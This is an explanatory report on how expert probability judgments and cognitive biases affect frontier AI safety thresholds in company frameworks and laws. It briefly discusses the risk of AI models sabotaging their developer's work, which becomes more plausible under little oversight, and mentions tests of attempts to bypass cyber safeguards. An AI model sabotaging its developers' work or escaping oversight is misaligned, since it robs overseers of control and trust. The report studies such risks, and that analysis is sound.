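# Bias in the expert probability judgments behind frontier AI safety thresholds

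## What do experts estimate when an AI company applies a safety threshold?

Frontier AI safety thresholds are points, set in advance, at which the developer of a highly capable AI model has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Developers set them because a model that helps a biologist or a programmer may also help someone cause catastrophic harm, for instance with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Tests alone can rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold, because they only measure what it does on set tasks. Companies rely on experts to judge how much those abilities would help an attacker and how likely harm would then become. If those experts err in a consistent direction, developers will add safeguards too late or when nobody needs them.

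AI companies set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which model capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies began writing frameworks voluntarily, but that legislation such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly requires them.

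### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares ways of setting safety thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) outlines one in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

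Civil aviation has used risk thresholds for decades. Under the US rule, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents this rule as a model. Aviation regulators have failure data and an understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have little of either, and the Forum gives this as a reason why most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are easier to measure.

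Capability thresholds still depend on probability judgments. Somebody has to decide which ability makes harm likely enough to matter, and Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to set the thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), nearly all its members' biological thresholds depend on whether a model "significantly" helps people with limited scientific training, or on a near-synonym, and the Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgment about what counts as significant. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a further threshold for models that have already crossed the first, which is whether the model is safe enough to release with its new safeguards in place. To apply it, a company has to judge how well the safeguards will work against people who are trying to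 get round them.

### The quantities

Anterola and colleagues reduce the expected harm from one kind of attack to a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate it once with the model and once without, and take the difference. An expert may therefore have to supply any of the following:

- The baseline, which is the probability of success or harm without the model.
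- The probability of success with the model. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they have the model, compared with the tools they would otherwise use.
- The number of attempts. Murray and colleagues split this into the number of people or groups who try and the number of attempts each makes, because a model might tempt newcomers and also let existing attackers work faster.
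- The harm per success, in deaths or in money.
- The effect of safeguards, meaning how much of the model's help they keep away from attackers.

An example with invented numbers shows how these estimates combine. Suppose that without the model, someone seriously attempts a certain kind of attack once every 25 years, and 5% of attempts succeed. The yearly probability of a successful attack is then 0.04 × 5%, or 0.2%. If the model increases attempts by half and doubles the success rate, the probability becomes 0.06 × 10%, or 0.6%. Two changes that each look moderate have together tripled the risk. If each successful attack would kill 50,000 people, expected deaths rise from 100 to 300 a year.

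If safeguards deny the model's help to half the people who would misuse it, roughly half of the 0.4-point rise remains. An expert who believes they stop nine in ten would estimate a rise of only 0.04 points, so this one belief can change the answer as much as everything before it. It is also poorly supported. Anterola and colleagues express the effect of different ways of releasing a model as a single multiplier, and they say it is the part of their cyber estimates with the weakest basis.

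The harm from each successful attack can also change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study to Murray and colleagues' paper, separately counts the uplift from being able to attack larger and better-defended victims.

Real estimates have the same structure but much wider uncertainty ranges. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly probability that an individual or a very small group starts an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. The baseline was 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then assumed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to do the necessary laboratory work by 10 percentage points and also helped with the planning. The estimate rose to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Even with the planning help, the 10-point uplift on the laboratory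 task raised the estimated yearly risk by less than one percentage point, so the uplift measured in a study can't be used directly as the increase in risk.

### Three times the risk, or 0.4 points more

In the invented example, the rise from 0.2% to 0.6% a year is a threefold increase, or 0.4 percentage points. Only the increase in percentage points can be compared directly with a risk threshold. At 50,000 deaths per success, it adds 200 expected deaths a year. A rise from one in a million to three in a million a year is also threefold, but it adds only 0.1 expected deaths a year.

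A mistake in the baseline also affects the two measures differently, and the effect depends on which quantity the expert estimated. An expert who believes the baseline is 0.2% and reports a rise to 0.6% may have estimated the 0.6% directly, or may have estimated that the model triples the risk and then multiplied. The table gives the true increase in each case, assuming the expert's only mistake was the baseline.

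| True baseline | If the 0.6% was right | If the tripling was right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | sixfold, 0.5 points | threefold, 0.2 points |
| 0.2% | threefold, 0.4 points | threefold, 0.4 points |
| 0.4% | 1.5-fold, 0.2 points | threefold, 0.8 points |

If the true baseline is 0.1%, both experts set it too high. The expert who estimated 0.6% directly gets the ratio badly wrong but only slightly understates the added risk in percentage points. The expert who multiplied gets the ratio right but reports twice the true added risk.

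The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways that companies define "without the model". Some compare with the tools of a fixed past year, others with whatever is available now. Suppose the risk was 0.2% with the older tools and other products have since raised it to 0.5%. A new model that raises it to 0.6% then adds 0.4 percentage points by the first method and 0.1 by the second. The Forum warns that the second method allows "risk creep", in which each model adds too little to cross a threshold but the total risk keeps rising. Using a fixed year avoids this, but it counts changes the newest model did not cause as part of that model's effect.

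### Why counting past events does not work

Insurers estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires. Nobody can do the same for the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks address, partly because they are so rare. If none has occurred in fifty years, the yearly probability could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is nearly thirty times the invented baseline of 0.2%, so fifty years without an event rules out very high estimates but is too little evidence to distinguish 0.2% from 0.6%.

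The technology is also new, so even a good historical record describes a world without the model and can at best supply the baseline. Murray and colleagues turned to experts because they found little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI. In biology, even the baseline is hard to estimate. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to noisy biological data and to the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work, which people learn by practice and seldom write down.

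Unlike earthquakes, attackers also adapt to the defender's plans. *Rare Events* (2009), a study that JASON, a group of scientific advisers, wrote for the US Department of Defense, names this adaptation as one of the main obstacles to forecasting catastrophic terrorism. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* similarly argues that a tree of event probabilities is not enough on its own to model terrorism, because intelligent adversaries choose their actions to suit their own aims.

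Much of the evidence is secret, so each expert judges from only part of it. Intelligence agencies know things about hostile groups that a company's biologists do not, and the company has test results that outsiders never see.

The baseline is uncertain even for cybercrime, which happens every day. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures are consistent because the FBI's covers only what people chose to report to one agency, but an analyst who used it as the baseline would greatly underestimate the damage. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues consider the evidence too thin for any defensible number. Righetti gave one anyway, with a range spanning nearly two orders of magnitude.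 It seems reasonable to prefer an explicit and very uncertain number to a vague adjective, as long as the number is always reported with its range.

### Bias, scatter and disagreement

Suppose the true rise in yearly risk is 0.4 points, and five experts answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Their answers vary widely, but the average is exactly right. This is random scatter, and asking more people helps. If they instead answer 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, they agree much better but are all too low. This is bias, a systematic error, and asking a hundred more experts with the same habit would only make the wrong answer seem more certain. Elicitation bias means systematic errors that come from how people think, what they want, or how somebody asks them.

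Agreement among evaluators is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that thresholds should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. This is a sensible way to reduce variation between evaluators, but evaluators who share a bias would easily meet the requirement.

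Experts may also disagree honestly, because they reason carefully from different evidence or from different views of how many people want to carry out an attack. Righetti cites two published analyses of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, that used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. At least one of them must be far off, but the gap alone does not show that either author was biased. Averaging the two would hide the assumption they disagree on, which is probably the most useful thing a decision-maker could learn from them.

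We can show that experts' probabilities are biased only if we know whether the events happened. Experts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. For example, an expert who gives each of 50 events a 10% chance is well calibrated at that level if about five of them happen. If fifteen happen, the probabilities were too low. A skilled forecaster must also be able to tell a dangerous case from a harmless one, and someone who gives every event the same average rate can be perfectly calibrated without being able to do this.

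This check is mostly impossible for the numbers behind a safety threshold. At 0.2% a year, about 500 separate forecasts would have to reach their deadlines before one event could be expected. JASON said that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not occurred. Researchers can instead score experts on questions that do get answered, such as test results or the outcomes of trials, and then argue about how far that record applies to rare events.

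### Which way the error points

A threshold turns an estimate into a yes or a no, so the same bias can be harmless in one case and change the decision in another. If a company's limit is a rise of 0.5 points, an estimate of 0.01 when the truth is 0.02 makes no difference. If experts say 0.4 when the truth is 0.6, the company releases a model with too little protection. If they say 0.6 when the truth is 0.4, it restricts a model that was within the limit, and biologists doing legitimate work lose a useful tool or wait longer for it. The Frontier Model Forum identifies both problems, safeguards built too early and safeguards that arrive late. They are not equally serious, because a company can lift a needless restriction, while the harms the frameworks address may be irreversible.

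Many specialists expect companies to err towards underestimating risk when they assess themselves. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest of all. Participants also generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. The survey collected opinions about this bias and did not measure whether companies' estimates are biased.

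A bias towards high estimates does not always lead to excessive caution. Overestimating the danger of the model pushes the decision towards restriction, but overestimating how many attackers the safeguards stop pushes it towards release. Overestimating the baseline can push it either way, depending on whether the expert estimated the final risk or a multiplier on the baseline.

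## Where do the published frameworks depend on expert judgment?

A company applying a frontier safety framework follows roughly the same steps for every model. Its staff describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, specify the ability that would make this likely enough to matter, test for that ability, interpret the results and decide what to do. Only the testing step produces measurements, and someone still has to choose the tests and decide what score would be worrying.

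Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, that it would revise the framework, but it still applied the 2025 wording to a new model in September.

### From a threat to a threshold

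OpenAI sets capability thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The requirement that dangers be measurable can exclude some regardless of their size. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics without capability thresholds, partly because its staff cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. Experts may therefore never have to estimate a probability for a danger that the company doesn't know how to test.

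For the dangers that remain, the company describes an ability. The table shows some of the wording and what it leaves to the expert.

| Threshold | Wording | What an expert has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | How much uplift is significant |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | How likely the damage must be, and how large |
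| OpenAI, known biological and chemical threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | How much uplift is meaningful |
| OpenAI, the most dangerous cyber abilities | unknown flaws found and exploited in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and how well defended |
| Anthropic, automated research | "plausible" that automation explains much of a doubling in the rate of progress | How probable "plausible" is |

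Neither company attaches a number to these phrases. Suppose two experts both believe that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 6%. One calls this significant because the chance has tripled. The other disagrees because 94 novices in 100 would still fail. Two other experts might estimate very different amounts of uplift and both call it significant. A company that records only the verdicts can't tell whether its experts disagree about the model's effect or about what "significant" means. Undefined words also make it harder to detect motivational bias, the distortion that arises when people have a stake in the answer. An expert who would like the model to stay below the threshold can give an honest estimate of uplift but require a larger amount before calling it significant.

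The companies are more exact about severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. For novel weapons, it specifies consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition, but COVID-19 killed at least about a thousand times as many. An expert who advises both companies on the probability of catastrophe is therefore estimating the probability of different events.

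The baselines differ as well. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and it names no year for known weapons. A fixed year prevents the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. But over time, experts will find it harder to picture what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021.

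Google DeepMind comes closer to asking for expected harm. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns uplift that leads to additional expected harm at a severe scale. Experts applying it must estimate how many people would try and how much damage they would do, as well as whether they would succeed. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved the highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. If a model tripled the chances of an attacker who might have succeeded without it, an expert could reasonably answer yes to Anthropic's question and no to Meta's.

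### Choosing and reading the tests

Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The first version of its policy, in 2023, was more specific. It relied on tests chosen in advance, with a sixfold safety buffer so that they would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 the company replaced this with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the threshold. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that its staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer and had relied partly on rough predictions.

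The current version calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This lets the company use the best evidence it has at the time, which seems sensible when good tests go out of date within months. But it also removes the protection of a fixed test, which requires the company to say in advance which results would worry it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

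For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then interprets the results using "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It can ask for laboratory studies or more work by outside experts before it decides. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. It gives no figure for how far the real ability might exceed the test result, so the group also has to estimate that gap.

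Numbers in a threshold don't necessarily make it easier to apply. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. The company illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold improvement overall. At twice the rate, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

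To apply this threshold, an expert has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, then judge whether the difference from the actual pace came from automation or from the company hiring more people and buying more chips. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the automation, so even perfect measurements of progress would not show whether automation caused the difference.

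Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Its reason was that whatever was slowing the field might continue to offset the help from AI. This is a fair argument about the risk of runaway progress, but it means that two models with the same effect on research could be judged differently, depending on how quickly other sources of progress decline.

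Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Revising it is better than keeping a definition that misses the danger, but the people who revise a threshold usually know how their latest models perform, so motivational bias can affect the revision too. Outsiders can see each change and its stated reason in the published changelog, but they can't tell from it whether anyone would have proposed the change if the models had been weaker.

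### Ruling a threshold in or out

The verdict also depends on what a company requires the evidence to show. It can add safeguards only after evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, which is called ruling the capability in. Or it can add them unless evidence shows that the model has not crossed it, which requires ruling the capability out.

The same expert estimate can lead to opposite decisions, depending on a company's rule for acting. If experts put the probability that a model gives significant uplift at 30%, a company that acts only when it is 90% sure of the danger will do nothing, while a company that acts unless it is 95% sure there is no danger will add safeguards.

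Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections called ASL-3. These include automatic filters on dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. The company added them because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, as it had been able to do for earlier models. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

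Ruling out protects better against a moderate underestimate. In the example, the company would leave the safeguards off only if an expert said less than 5% instead of 30%. But the decision now depends on small probabilities. If the evidence supports 8% and the expert says 4%, the company releases the model without the safeguards. The approach also makes it harder to learn how accurate the experts are, because once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out whether the model crossed the threshold.

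In February 2026 Anthropic faced the same difficulty with automated research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This promise made the determination matter less, and such commitments may be useful when experts cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

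Within a month, OpenAI went from not ruling out that a model had reached a threshold to finding that it had. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cyber thresholds. It based this judgment on tests and expert assessments over a few days. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On September 1, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model does meet the threshold.

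The later finding rested on stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the test material in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. An attack that works on real software directly proves an ability, and a company can't safely get the same kind of proof for a biological weapon. Even so, someone had to judge that successes like these counted as "many" critical systems.

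OpenAI had less to support its next decision, which was whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Under the 2025 framework, the company is to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not define that standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for the previous model. The framework gives no refusal rate that counts as sufficient. The company also relied on monitoring and limits on access, and its leaders had to judge how well all these measures would work together against real attackers.

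### What "very low" means

Anthropic states its judgments about likelihood most plainly in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. The report considers the company's models together with their safeguards and gives each of four risks a short label. The risks of sabotage by AI models and of known chemical and biological weapons are both "very low but not negligible". The risk from automated research is "very low", and the risk from novel weapons is "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report's summary gives no probabilities with these labels.

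Readers can probably rank the labels, but they can't tell how far apart they are. Suppose the harm would be a million deaths. If "very low" means a probability of one in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, but if it means one in 100,000, the expected harm is 10. Both readings seem natural, and experiments have found that people attach very different numbers to words such as "unlikely". If "low" describes the experts' best guess, "substantial uncertainty" could mean that the true probability is far higher, and most of the expected harm may then come from the cases in which the best guess is too low.

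Anthropic is more exact when it compares one risk with another. It focuses on sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by half or more. It reasons that an increase of half would make the expected harm of the sabotage about half that of the catastrophe. The arithmetic is correct, but without a starting probability, readers can't calculate the added risk in percentage points.

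The report also describes the conditions under which Anthropic would judge serious sabotage more or less likely. Anthropic would consider it very unlikely if its models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These descriptions are more useful than the label because employees and outside reviewers can check which one is closer to the truth. The descriptions also give them a reason to revisit the label whenever the company hands more work to its models.

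Risk labels are hard to compare over time because the scenarios they apply to also change. In February, Anthropic described the danger from novel weapons as damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, the policy's threshold covered damage comparable to COVID-19's or worse. The July description includes everything in the February one and some less extreme events, so on severity alone its probability must be at least as high. Experts who call the risk "low" under the February description may not consider it low under the July one.

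### Who makes the final decision

Anthropic's own experts draft each risk report, and other staff comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers' AI would pose anyway.

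An outside review is required if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the automated research threshold and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. If the company's experts wrongly judge that a model is below the threshold, the second requirement doesn't apply, even though a review might have caught the mistake. The Trust can still ask for one, but someone there would first have to suspect a mistake.

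OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its recommendations or make decisions without it. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. So in both companies, the people who make the final judgment are responsible for the business as well as for safety.

The final judgment has also become broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its leaders now have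 to say whether the benefits of their models justify the risks. That requires estimating what competitors will do and what good the company's continued work will bring, and biologists and security experts are not well placed to estimate either.

OpenAI, too, may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first assess that the change would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. An expert who overestimates the danger from the competitor's model will make OpenAI's own contribution to the overall risk look smaller than it is.

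### Numbers instead of words

One proposed remedy is to state the limit as a numerical risk threshold. For example, a company might announce that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than 10,000 people. Its experts could still disagree, but they would all be estimating the same probability. Outsiders could compare companies and ask why one accepts ten times the risk of another. To relax its standard, the company would have to change a published figure, rather than quietly require a larger risk before calling it "significant".

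The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough. Righetti's estimate for an epidemic with AI assistance ranged from 0.15% to 13% a year, and most limits a company might seriously consider would fall inside a range like that. OpenAI makes a similar concession in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It would like to support its decisions with safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries. But it expects that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complications.

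With such wide ranges, the way a company combines its experts' answers can decide the outcome. Suppose three experts estimate the added risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 5%, and the limit is 1%. The model passes if the company uses the median (0.3%) but fails if it uses the mean (1.8%). If the company chooses between them after seeing the answers, the limit offers no protection. A numerical limit also gives a precise target to any company that shades its estimates to stay below a threshold, which the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey thought companies may do.

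These are good reasons not to base the decision on a single figure alone. They are weaker reasons to leave the figure unstated, since a label such as "low" rests on the same uncertain beliefs and makes them harder to examine. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. Experts can then make the hardest estimates before anyone knows which model a strict threshold would hold back. This should reduce motivational bias, but it won't correct experts' honest mistakes about how likely attacks are.

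The law has so far let companies decide how to define and assess their own thresholds. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and the rules have inherited some of their vagueness. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their thresholds, along with summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It gives numbers for severity (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident), but for likelihood it says only that the risk must be "foreseeable and material".

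The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, and to define in advance what level of risk they will accept. But the estimates may be qualitative, such as "unlikely", and developers may define their risk levels by capabilities alone. A company can therefore comply with both the code and the Californian law without estimating a numerical probability of catastrophe.

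## How do anchors, wording and answer scales change one expert's number?

A company that asks its experts for a probability has to choose how to ask. It may first show them an earlier estimate or mention the limit that applies, and it may ask for a percentage, odds or a range. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that such choices change people's answers, usually without their noticing. Much of the research goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which argued that people estimate probabilities with a few mental shortcuts. These are generally useful but sometimes cause large errors in a consistent direction.

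### Numbers an expert has already seen

Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Other psychologists think that merely considering a number brings to mind reasons why it could be right.

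Anchors can shift experts' estimates even in their own field. *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis* describes a study from the mid-1980s in which estate agents and students estimated a house's value after receiving detailed information about it, including a list price that the researchers varied. For every $1,000 difference in list price, the agents' estimates differed by about $410 and the students' by about $480. The agents insisted that they had ignored the list price.

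The effect also appears with small probabilities. Noba's *Judgment and Decision Making*, a teaching text, asks readers whether more than 10 in 1,000 clients of the big accounting firms have significant management fraud, and then how many do. Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle asked practising auditors a similar question in 1981. Those who first considered 10 in 1,000 gave an average estimate of about 17 in 1,000, while those who first considered 200 in 1,000 gave an average of about 43 in 1,000.

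The threshold itself can act as an anchor. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review of studies in four occupational areas, describes an experiment in which judges read about a serious injury and decided how much compensation to award. Half of them first ruled on whether the case met the $75,000 minimum for a federal court, which it obviously did. They awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for the other judges. A company puts its experts in the same position as the first group if it asks whether a model adds more than one percentage point of risk before asking how much it adds. Experts who would otherwise have said 0.1 percentage points will tend to answer too high, and those who would have said 10 will tend to answer too low.

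Organisers may also show experts a baseline so that everyone compares the model with the same situation. In one exercise, for example, cybersecurity experts saw a baseline of 25%. Seeing a baseline can pull the next estimate down towards it. Suppose an expert would have put the yearly probability of a successful attack with the model at 0.6%. If they first see a baseline of 0.2% and adjust only halfway from there to 0.6%, they answer 0.4%, and the estimated increase falls from 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points.

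Even a high anchor can shrink the rise in risk that an expert attributes to a model. Suppose an expert has just read an estimate of 5%, and it pulls both their baseline estimate and their estimate with the model 30% of the way towards it. The baseline goes from 0.2% to 1.64%, and the estimate with the model goes from 0.6% to 1.92%. Both are now much higher, but the difference between them has fallen from 0.4 to 0.28 percentage points, and a threefold increase has become an increase of about a sixth. If the organisers ask directly for the rise, a high anchor pushes the answer up instead.

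### Ranges that are too narrow

If experts' 90% ranges were well calibrated, they would contain the true value nine times out of ten. In most experiments, they contain it only 30% to 60% of the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. To test whether knowing the subject helps, the researchers asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half.

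The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed it about as often as the novices' ranges did. In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident. Company leaders could easily make the same mistake and take a specialist's narrow range as a sign that the question is nearly settled.

People may give narrow ranges partly because they want to be useful. A range from 0.001% to 50% would almost certainly contain the true risk, but it would be of little use to a committee. Detailed training may help. McKenzie and colleagues describe an earlier study in which professional auditors received such training, and their 98% ranges then contained the true value 93% of the time. The study had no comparison group, so the result could be due to the training, the auditors' profession or the way the researchers asked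 the questions.

Anchoring may also make experts' ranges too narrow, because experts who first give a best guess might move too little from it in either direction. If so, organisers could get wider ranges by asking for the best guess last. But the evidence conflicts. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues describe one study in which giving a best guess first narrowed the ranges and another in which it widened them, possibly because experts and novices react differently.

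Narrow ranges tend to make catastrophic risks look smaller. Suppose an expert's best guess for the added yearly risk is 0.2%, with a 90% range from 0.05% to 0.8%. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average of the possible values is about 0.3%. Now suppose that ranges like this one contain the true value only half the time. The correct 90% range would then run from about 0.007% to 6%, and the average would be about 1.5%. The expected harm is five times as large with the same best guess, because widening the range raises the high values by much more than it lowers the low ones.

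Overconfidence also weakens the protection of having to rule out a capability, because overconfident experts will feel 95% sure on too little evidence that a model is below a threshold.

### Vivid scenarios and forgotten base rates

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman call availability. In one experiment they first published in 1973, people listened to a list of names and then judged whether it contained more men or more women. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous. People asked to recall the names remembered about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the others, which fits the availability explanation.

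Doctors seem to use the same shortcut. They may overestimate the chance of unusual outcomes because vivid cases are easier to recall than ordinary ones, according to *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use of treatments?*, a plan for a study of doctors' judgments.

For catastrophic attacks, nearly all the examples experts can draw on are imaginary. Tversky and Kahneman note that an expedition can seem extremely dangerous if its planners vividly picture many difficulties, even unlikely ones, but that the planners may badly underestimate the risk if some dangers never occur to them. Experts who spend a week writing scenarios in which a model helps an attacker will find such attacks easy to imagine, and listing the separate ways to succeed can raise their estimates further. They have probably spent less time imagining attackers succeeding without the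 model, so their estimate of its uplift is likely to be too high. Experts who have written no scenarios may make the opposite mistake, since they can't remember any attack of this kind.

A detailed scenario can also make people overlook how rarely such things happen. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, participants read short descriptions of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each was an engineer. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. For any given description, the odds that the person was an engineer should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first case, but the two sets of answers were almost identical. One description, of a capable and well-liked man, contained nothing relevant to his profession, yet people in both conditions put the probability at 50%.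 When they had no description, they correctly said 70% or 30%.

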